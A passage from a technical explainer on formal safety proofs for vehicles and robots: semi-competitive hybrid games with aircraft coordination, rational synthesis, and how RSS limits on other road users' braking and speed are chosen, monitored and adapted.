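Overestimating the opponent's abilities is also no longer safe. A proof against an adversary still holds if the adversary has fewer moves than assumed, but a proof that relies on a partner's cooperation can fail if the partner has fewer moves. For example, if Angel can only climb and Demon turns out to be unable to descend, they collide.

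A Demon who also wants to avoid the collision stops the game before it happens, so letting Demon decide when the motion and the loop end no longer forces the controller to be safe at every moment. If both players in the earlier example of two robots on a line have the goal x < y, Angel wins from every state in which the robots have not yet touched, even if her robot is about to crash, because Demon plays no rounds. Time does not stop on a real road, so a modeller has to fix the duration some other way. The aircraft game does this by calculating the height difference after exactly 10 seconds.

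### If neither pilot sees the other's choice

Butte and Platzer's games are sequential and give both players perfect information, so Demon sees Angel's direction before picking his own. Real pilots may have to decide at the same time. Each knows that the other wants to avoid a collision, but neither can infer from this who should climb.

Suppose each pilot climbs with probability p, independently of the other. They choose the same direction with probability

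p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²,

which is never less than one half. Two pilots with the same goal and the same way of deciding therefore collide at least half the time in this example, although the formula for the sequential game is true.

If the players choose simultaneously, a model that makes the controller choose first is conservative only when the opponent is an adversary. With a cooperative opponent, the model is too optimistic because it lets the opponent see the controller's choice and adapt to it. Proving the theorem for the opposite order as well doesn't help, since two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can do so in either order but can still collide if they choose simultaneously.

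The risk is lower if each pilot can see the other aircraft's movement, even after a delay. Suppose the pilots need 3 seconds to notice that they have chosen the same direction, and then both choose again at random. They can try at the start, after 3 seconds and after 6 seconds. A fourth attempt, after 9 seconds, would leave one second, enough for only 50 feet of separation. The probability that all three attempts fail is one in eight.

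Pilots can also fail by relying on each other. Suppose each may stay level, climb or descend. One manoeuvre is enough, so each pilot may leave it to the other, and if both do, they collide. Butte and Platzer say in their abstract that their logic solves this problem, and it does for players who take turns. Whoever moves last sees that the other aircraft has stayed level and can no longer rely on it to manoeuvre. But the order of moves solves the problem, not the shared goal. Two pilots who decide simultaneously, or who each believe that the other will move last, can still collide. Butte and Platzer warn in their introduction that misunderstandings may cause crashes even when both players are willing to cooperate.

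The 2002 Überlingen collision shows that aircraft can collide even when both crews want to avoid it. Both aircraft had received instructions from TCAS, the forerunner of ACAS X, but Cleaveland and colleagues point out that pilots in such encounters may differ in what they know about the situation.

If one aircraft still had time to climb and the other to descend when the instructions came, a semi-competitive formula with shared goals would have been true of that encounter. The crash would not have refuted a proof of it, because the proof would have assumed successful coordination.

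A fixed convention can provide that coordination. If the aircraft heading east always climbs and the other always descends, the pilots can decide simultaneously and still stay apart. The proof then relies on both pilots following the convention, much as RSS relies on drivers following traffic rules. The shared goal gives them a reason to follow it, but both need to know it and apply it correctly.

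### Rational synthesis

Researchers who construct controllers automatically also use the goals of other agents. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) argues that it is often easier to identify what people or sophisticated robots want than to model their behaviour in detail. It distinguishes rational synthesis, which constructs a system that works whenever the agents around it pursue their goals, from rational verification, which checks whether an existing system works under the same condition. Butte and Platzer's logic is also for checking existing systems, including their continuous motion.

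In *Rational Synthesis* (2009), Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig give the system and every agent around it an objective. They then look for a strategy for the system and one for each agent, so that the system meets its objective and no other agent has a reason to deviate while the system's strategy stays fixed. The user chooses what counts as a reason to deviate. One option is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

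In the aircraft game with shared goals, "climb" for the ownship and "descend" for the intruder is a solution, and the intruder would lose by climbing instead. If the intruder has no preference, it has no reason to change direction whether it is climbing or descending, so "climb" for both aircraft is also stable. The definition can still select the safe pair, but the intruder has no particular reason to descend.

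*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) distinguishes two versions of the problem that treat this case differently:

- The existential version requires the system to succeed with at least one stable combination of strategies for the other agents.
- The universal version requires it to succeed with every stable combination, and at least one must exist.

The existential version has a solution against an indifferent intruder, but the universal version does not. Semi-competitive logic gives the same answer as the existential version because an indifferent Demon always helps.

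Agents that share a goal can still get stuck in a stable combination of plans that fails to achieve it. Suppose a robot has to pass through a double door, with a person holding each half shut, and everybody wants the robot to get through. If both people plan never to open their half, neither can let the robot through by changing only their own plan. Keeping the door shut is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the universal version has no solution.

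A stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, also requires each agent's plan to be the best choice in situations that never arise. Suppose one person decides first and the other can see the result. Once the first half is open, the second person's best choice is to open the second half, so the first person opens the first half and the robot gets through. Butte and Platzer compare their method to this concept because both work backwards from the end of the game. Both also require the second person to see what the first one did.

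Bloem and colleagues suggest a stronger requirement for rational synthesis: the system should work for any behaviour with which the other agents still meet their own specifications, not only in one chosen equilibrium. An ownship that descends meets this requirement if the intruder's goal is to climb, since the aircraft then separate. The same ownship fails it if the intruder is indifferent, because an intruder that also descends still meets its specification. If the intruder's goal is to avoid a collision, the requirement holds automatically, since it excludes every intruder that collides with the ownship. Meeting it therefore does not show whether two pilots who both want to avoid a collision will choose opposite directions.

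### Relying on a partner only for progress

A controller can use the opponent's cooperation to reach its goal without depending on it for safety. The delivery robot can cross a crowded path only if pedestrians make room, but it can remain passively safe whether or not they do. The proof must show that a single control strategy achieves both. If the two claims are proved separately, the robot might be safe only if it never sets off, and able to cross only by driving in front of people.

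It needs a single strategy that makes progress with help and stays safe without it. A modeller can require this by adding the test

?(⟨β⟩P)

after each of Angel's moves, where β is the rest of the game and P is safety. Since ⟨β⟩P assumes an adversary, Angel may make only moves after which she could still stay safe if Demon stopped helping. A robot that crosses in stages and can always stop in time passes the test. In the two-aircraft game, neither of Angel's moves passes, because Demon can still copy it. Safety itself then depends on cooperation, and a modeller who accepts this should have evidence that the other pilot will see the first move and respond.

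Butte and Platzer assume that players always cooperate when it helps both, and leave players who sometimes fail to do so for future work. They say such players would have to actively agree to cooperate, as pilots might agree on a limit for their accelerations.

They also proposed extending the logic to three players, which Butte did in July 2026. In the new logic, the members of a coalition try to reach all their goals together, while players outside it may act as adversaries. To deal with the clock, the two pilots can form a coalition and the third player can decide when the motion stops. The pilots then have to stay clear of each other throughout, because the third player may stop the game at the worst moment.

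A formula in this logic can express that some coalition from a given set wins, or that all of them do. In Butte's example, a car driver and a motorcyclist each need 5 litres of petrol, but the filling station attendant has only 5 litres left and doesn't care who gets them. The car driver can win in a coalition with the attendant, and so can the motorcyclist, although only one of them can fill up. The formulas expressing that each has a winning coalition are both true, because they require only that such a coalition could form. A formula requiring the car driver to win in every coalition that includes him would be false, since on his own he depends on the attendant's choice.

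Butte leaves case studies and an implementation in a theorem prover to future work. The worked proofs in the two papers are about fruit juice and petrol, so they don't show how much either logic would reduce caution in a realistic model of air traffic.

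## How are limits on other people's behaviour chosen, and what if they are wrong?

Most of the proofs described so far assume limits on what other people do, such as how hard the car ahead will brake at most. A theorem can leave such a limit as a symbol, but using it in a real car requires choosing a number. A more cautious number is less likely to be wrong, but it makes the car slower or more hesitant.

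The RSS following distance shows the effect. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its one-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The table gives the safe distance for different values of b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The last column gives the number of cars that could use a lane each hour if all were 5 metres long and kept exactly that distance.

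| Assumed b_max | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 78 m | 1,310 |
| 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| 10 m/s² | 123 m | 850 |
| The front car can stop instantly | 168 m | 630 |

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) reports that some driver assistance systems use a fixed gap of two seconds. At 30 m/s that is 60 metres, which would allow about 1,660 cars an hour, more than any value in the table.

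The distance also depends on the rear car's own parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, puts a human driver's response time at about 2 seconds. With that value and a b_max of 8 m/s², the distance rises from 111 to 172 metres. Intel describes its parameter values as "only suggestions".

### What is physically possible

Ideally, the limit comes from physics, because then nobody can exceed it. For example, a car's braking force can't be greater than the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a level road, this limits deceleration to μg, or about 9.8 m/s² if μ is 1.

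But the friction coefficient μ can be greater than 1 for some materials, so Koopman and colleagues point out that a rigorous proof cannot limit it without restricting which tyres people fit. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but some on public roads probably can. Owners can install better brakes and tyres, and how hard a car brakes also depends on the strength of the driver's leg. Manufacturers could limit how hard new cars can brake, but if the limit were too strict, those cars would take longer to stop and would have more crashes of other kinds.

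For pedestrians, the physical limit is far above normal behaviour. IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, lists measured speeds from several studies. The last column below shows how much room the delivery robot would need for passive safety, which requires it to be at rest in any collision:

| Measurement | Speed | Distance the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average on a crosswalk without signals | 1.5 m/s | 1.3 m |
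| Fastest walking in a laboratory | 1.8 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Fastest jogging in a laboratory | 4.0 m/s | 3.0 m |
| Fastest jaywalker in one study | 4.6 m/s | 3.5 m |
| Fastest runner | 12.4 m/s | 8.9 m |

The last speed is roughly that of the world's fastest sprinters. A robot that allowed for that speed would need about as much room as when it had to avoid every collision with a walking pedestrian, and it would again freeze on a busy path.

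### What recordings show

Designers can instead measure what people do. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 other road users, most of them pedestrians and cyclists. A program searched the video for situations such as a car driving behind another road user, and the most extreme value in each kind of situation became the limit.

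In 328 cases with another vehicle in front, that vehicle never braked harder than about 2 m/s². This would be a dangerous value for b_max. The rear car in the example brakes at 4 m/s², so it would have better brakes than the rules assume for the front car, and the original RSS formula does not work in that case. Koopman and colleagues derived a replacement that looks at the moment when the cars' speeds match:

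(v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + b_max)ρ² + Δ²/(2(b_min − b_max)).

Here Δ is the speed at which the gap is closing when the response time ends:

Δ = v_r − v_f + (a + b_max)ρ.

If both cars drive at 14 m/s, about the campus speed limit, the replacement formula allows the rear car to follow at 9 metres. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 39 metres. At 9 metres, it could hit the front car after about 1.3 seconds, while travelling about 12 m/s faster than the front car.

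A short recording rarely contains an emergency. If the next encounter is like the 328 recorded ones, the front driver has a 1 in 329 chance of braking harder than any of the recorded drivers did. A delivery van can easily follow 329 vehicles in a week.

Recordings have a different problem when the limit is a minimum. RSS requires a lower bound on how hard a driver will brake when she has to. Certad and colleagues give 0.0001 m/s² for a vehicle following the automated car, and at that rate a car travelling at 14 m/s would take almost 39 hours to stop. The value is this low because their program recorded the gentlest braking in ordinary traffic, when nobody needed to stop quickly.

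Measurement errors can also make behaviour look more extreme than it was. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared four collections of driving data. They counted how many road users sped up or slowed down by more than 6 m/s²:

| Data (training set where there are several) | Recorded by | Road users | Share above 6 m/s² |
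|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Sensors on cars | 40.9 million | 9.6% |
| Argoverse 2 | Sensors on cars | 8.1 million | 11.7% |
| nuPlan | Sensors on cars | 12.9 million | 1.3% |
| DeepUrban | Drones | 0.9 million | 0.0% |

The drivers in the Lyft data probably do not brake that much harder than the drivers filmed by drones. The data also contains speeds of almost 100 m/s (360 km/h). Kurenkov and colleagues attribute the outliers mainly to noise and recommend filtering the data.

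Small errors have such a large effect because the program calculates acceleration from successive positions. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are positions measured a time Δt apart, the estimate is

(p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁)/Δt².

When a car's position is measured ten times a second, errors of 1.5 centimetres can make it appear to accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s² while it is driving at constant speed. Filtering removes these false values but may also remove a real emergency stop, which looks much the same in the data and is the event the designers most need to know about.

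Noise may also have affected the pedestrian limits from Aachen. In 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, the highest speed was 8.2 m/s and the highest acceleration about 6.5 m/s². Somebody may have sprinted across the road, or the drone software may have misjudged a position or mistaken a cyclist for a pedestrian.

### Do drivers keep their distance?

RSS also assumes that the driver behind keeps a safe distance. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) checked a safety-distance rule against 14.3 million data points from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and scored drivers from 0 to 1 on how well they kept to it. The overall score was 0.867. Over half of the drivers kept to the rule strictly, and hardly any scored below 0.4.

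Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that most drivers follow the rule strictly or deviate only slightly. That is not enough for a proof, because its assumption is false for every driver who deviates at all, although a slight deviation may be harmless if the safe distance includes a margin. Bogdoll and colleagues' rule may also differ from the RSS distance, so the share of drivers who keep the RSS distance could be higher or lower than the share who follow their rule.

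Tailgating causes crashes. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* explains that German insurers began studying it with Dresden University of Technology partly because accidents caused by insufficient distance had become more frequent.

A single limit for everybody ignores differences between drivers, vehicles and roads. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a program that forecasts traffic for self-driving cars. The program uses a fixed response time of 0.8 seconds on highways but estimates the RSS limits on acceleration and braking from each road user's recent movements. This is meant to make the forecasts more realistic and less conservative.

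Such estimates suit forecasting better than proof. A driver who has cruised steadily for a minute has not shown how hard her car can brake. If the program infers a low braking limit from her gentle driving, it will be most wrong when she brakes hard because a child has run into the road.

### What the standards leave open

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 specifies which limits the designers of automated vehicles must consider. They have to allow for behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard's authors went through a set of common driving scenarios and asked which movements of other road users could be dangerous. IEEE gives these examples:

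| Scenario | Limits on the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving in front of another road user | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking, sideways drift |
| A pedestrian crossing the road | Speed, rate of turning, response time |

The standard includes the possibility that other road users at a junction will ignore a signal or give up their right of way. A proof that assumes everyone obeys the rules therefore needs a justification from outside the standard for excluding drivers who run red lights.

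The standard gives the limits as symbols, without values. When IEEE presented the standard in January 2022, it found only two relevant numbers in existing regulations. A UN regulation on automatic lane keeping treats braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation allows designers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². IEEE cites both as precedents, but the UN rule covers the automated car's own braking, so it is weak evidence of how hard the car ahead will brake. In the opening example, assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s², instead of 10 m/s², shortens the safe distance by 45 metres.

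The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" sets no minimum rate, so anyone choosing limits has to decide how rare an event must be to be excluded. Taken literally, the definition covers anything that somebody has measured once, including the sprinter in the table above. Yet IEEE suggests in the same presentation that human drivers do not expect the car ahead to brake as hard as possible or a pedestrian to jump into the road.

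Choosing these limits is partly a political decision. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* leaves the values to discussions between industry and standards bodies, probably with help from regulators. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" and can vary from place to place. A society can decide how much risk to accept, but this does not change how hard the car ahead can brake. If the agreed limit on that braking is too low, the car behind still counts as following the rules, but crashes become more likely.

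IEEE (2024) has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, with ways to choose values for these limits in a given scenario, update them as the scenario develops and validate the result. The IEEE working group says it has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, to the original standard. The standard and its amendment exclude errors in perception and prediction, and the group says that none of the three documents guarantees the safety of the whole system.

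### Ice, hills and worn brakes

Limits also change with the road. On a downhill slope with angle θ, a car can brake at no more than

g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

The first term is the friction available and the second is the pull of gravity down the hill. Suppose μ is 0.8 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice, and a car is travelling at 15 m/s:

| Road | Hardest braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 7.8 m/s² | 14 m |
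| Icy and level | 1.0 m/s² | 115 m |
| Icy, 5% downhill | 0.5 m/s² | 230 m |
| Icy, 10% downhill | 0 | The car does not stop |

A car that always allowed for the icy hill would be too cautious for anybody to use on a dry road, but if it always assumed a dry road, its safety proof would not apply in winter. Koopman and colleagues conclude that designing for a single worst case in all conditions is unlikely to produce a car that people want.

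The rear car's own limits may also be uncertain. Hot or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread can reduce its braking below the value assumed in the proof. In a bend, steering uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking.

Sensors add uncertainty that no proof can remove, because several measurements in a row could always be badly wrong. Designers could reduce that chance by taking more measurements, but collecting enough to reach a failure rate as low as one per billion hours might take too long for a car that has to react quickly.

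Koopman and colleagues reject replacing the fixed limits in the RSS formula with probability distributions, because the result would no longer be a proof of safety. They also object to picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because the proof would still depend on a probability without stating it.

One proposal is to divide the operating conditions into small regions, called micro-operational design domains. One region might be dry, level roads and another icy hills. Each region has strict limits, and engineers try to prove that the car is safe within them. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region, which it can estimate from evidence such as temperature or warnings from other cars. If it is unsure, it can choose a region with more cautious limits.

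The proposal separates what the proof establishes from what the car has to estimate, but a wrong estimate can still cause a crash. Conditions can also change while the car is braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road needs 25 metres to stop at 8 m/s². If it reaches ice after 10 metres and can then brake at only 1 m/s², it needs another 120 metres. A proof that assumes a dry road therefore applies only if the road is dry for the whole braking distance.

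### How a monitor detects a broken assumption

No method of choosing limits is certain to be right, so a car has to notice when somebody exceeds them. The ModelPlex monitors that Strauss and Mitsch use for RSS can do this. To derive a monitor, the tool starts from the formula

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺).

Here α is the model, x stands for the measurements at one moment, and x⁺ for the measurements at the next. One player makes every choice in α, so the formula is true if some behaviour that α permits leads from x to x⁺.

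A theorem prover simplifies this formula before the car drives anywhere. For the front car, the result looks roughly like this if t is the time between measurements:

0 < t ≤ ρ ∧ v_f ≥ 0 ∧ v_f⁺ ≥ 0
∧ −b_max t ≤ v_f⁺ − v_f ≤ at
∧ x_f⁺ − x_f = ½(v_f + v_f⁺)t.

The front car's acceleration no longer appears, because the monitor only has to check that some permitted acceleration fits the measurements. The second line checks the change in speed, and the third checks that the distance travelled matches that change. A computer can evaluate these conditions almost instantly.

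Suppose b_max is 8 m/s² and the front car slows from 30 to 29 m/s within 0.1 seconds. This limit allows a drop of only 0.8 m/s in that time, so the monitor raises an alarm. If all the conditions hold and the proof covered the earlier state, the new state is safe too.

Real measurements never satisfy the equation in the third line exactly, so a practical monitor needs a tolerance. If each speed measurement can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the estimated braking over 0.1 seconds can be wrong by 2 m/s². The monitor then can't distinguish braking at 8 m/s² from braking at 10. Comparing speeds half a second apart reduces the possible error to 0.4 m/s², but the alarm may come half a second later.

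A monitor can check only what has already happened. If it raises no alarm, everybody has kept to the limits so far, but the front driver may still break them in the next second.

### What is left after the alarm

If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the stopping point calculated from b_max moves backwards, which the safety proof had ruled out. Suppose the car brakes at 10 m/s² from 30 m/s while b_max is 8 m/s². The stopping point initially moves back at 7.5 metres per second, or about 0.75 metres in the first tenth of a second. By the time the car has stopped, it has moved back 11.25 metres. An early alarm therefore comes before most of this movement and gives the rear car a chance to respond.

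The original theorem no longer helps, but the same argument may work with a higher limit. Write b′ for the new limit, B for the braking the rear car can actually achieve, and τ for the time it needs before it starts to brake. If B is less than b′ and the rear car does not accelerate, it can still avoid a collision if

x_r + v_r τ + v_r²/(2B) < x_f + v_f²/(2b′).

Whether this holds depends on how much spare distance the rear car kept. A distance of 111 metres leaves room for it to accelerate during the response time and then brake at only 4 m/s². If it actually keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 86 metres, so it would be safe even if the front car stopped instantly.

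If the designers had instead relied on that harder braking and set the distance to 30 metres, the rear car would have no spare braking. If the front car then braked at 10 m/s², the rear car would hit it at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h, even though the assumed limit was wrong by only 2 m/s². Designers who assume weak braking for their own car therefore also protect it against other drivers who brake harder than assumed.

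If the condition fails, the rear car can still try to steer around the front car or at least slow down before the impact, but neither is guaranteed to work.

### Adjusting the limits to the person

Most pedestrians walk steadily towards their destination, so a limit loose enough to cover every runner is usually too cautious. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) lets a robot assume that people move purposefully, and trust that assumption less when a person's movements don't fit it.

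Their model gives each possible movement u in a state x a value Q(x, u), which is high if the movement brings the person closer to her presumed goal. The probability that she chooses u is proportional to

e^(βQ(x, u)).

If β is large, she almost always chooses the best movement. If β is zero, every movement is equally likely, so the model can't be used to predict where she is going. The robot keeps a probability for each possible value of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every movement it sees.

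A small example shows how quickly this works. Suppose a pedestrian can step forward, left or right. Stepping forward has value 1 because her goal is ahead, and the other steps have value 0. The robot starts out 90 per cent sure that β is 3 and gives a 10 per cent chance to β = 0. Then she steps left twice:

| | Probability that β = 0 | Predicted chance that her next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
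| Before the first step | 10% | 7% |
| After one step left | 45% | 17% |
| After two steps left | 86% | 29% |

Suppose the robot avoids any place where the chance of meeting her is above 10 per cent, though a real robot would need a much lower threshold. At first it may drive through the space to her left, but after she takes one unexpected step it will avoid that space. The method reacts quickly, but the robot may already be in the wrong place when she takes that step.

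Fisac and colleagues demonstrated their method with a quadcopter flying around a person. They combined worst-case limits on how far the quadcopter might stray from its planned path with probabilities for the person's movements, so the guarantee is also a probability.

Even when β is zero, the model does not describe a worst-case opponent. The chance that the pedestrian takes five steps in a row towards the robot is then 1 in 243, or 0.4 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the robot could ignore that possibility, even though an opponent in a hybrid game would choose it every time.

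*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to a worst-case game. The robot estimates how closely a person follows a model in which person and robot influence each other. It uses this estimate to limit which of the person's movements it considers possible, then looks for a safe response to the worst of them. As confidence in the model falls, the robot has to consider more movements. In tests using simulations and real traffic data, the method was less conservative than traditional safety methods.

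In a hybrid game, this means changing the opponent's test during play, much as the ownship in the ACAS X game can revise its estimate of the intruder's acceleration. The winning region against the full set of movements lies inside the winning region against the smaller set. A robot benefits from assuming the smaller set when it enters a state that is in the outer region but not the inner one. If the person then starts to use the full set, the robot has no winning strategy from that state, however quickly it updates its model. It could avoid this by staying in the inner region, but then it would be as cautious as a robot that always planned for the full set.

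Suppose the delivery robot is rolling at 0.5 m/s towards a pedestrian 2 metres away. If she walks at no more than 1.5 m/s, as assumed, it has enough room to stop. Instead, she suddenly jogs towards it at 4 m/s. The robot detects this after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², but she reaches it while it is still moving at about 0.14 m/s. This violates the guarantee that the robot will be at rest on contact, although its remaining speed adds little to the impact.

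A limit on how quickly people can change their speed would help. If the pedestrian can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², she covers at most 1.26 metres before the robot stops, and the robot covers less than 20 centimetres. Two metres is then enough, even if she eventually runs. But this limit also needs evidence, and if the 6.5 m/s² from the Aachen recordings is correct, she can still reach the robot before it stops.
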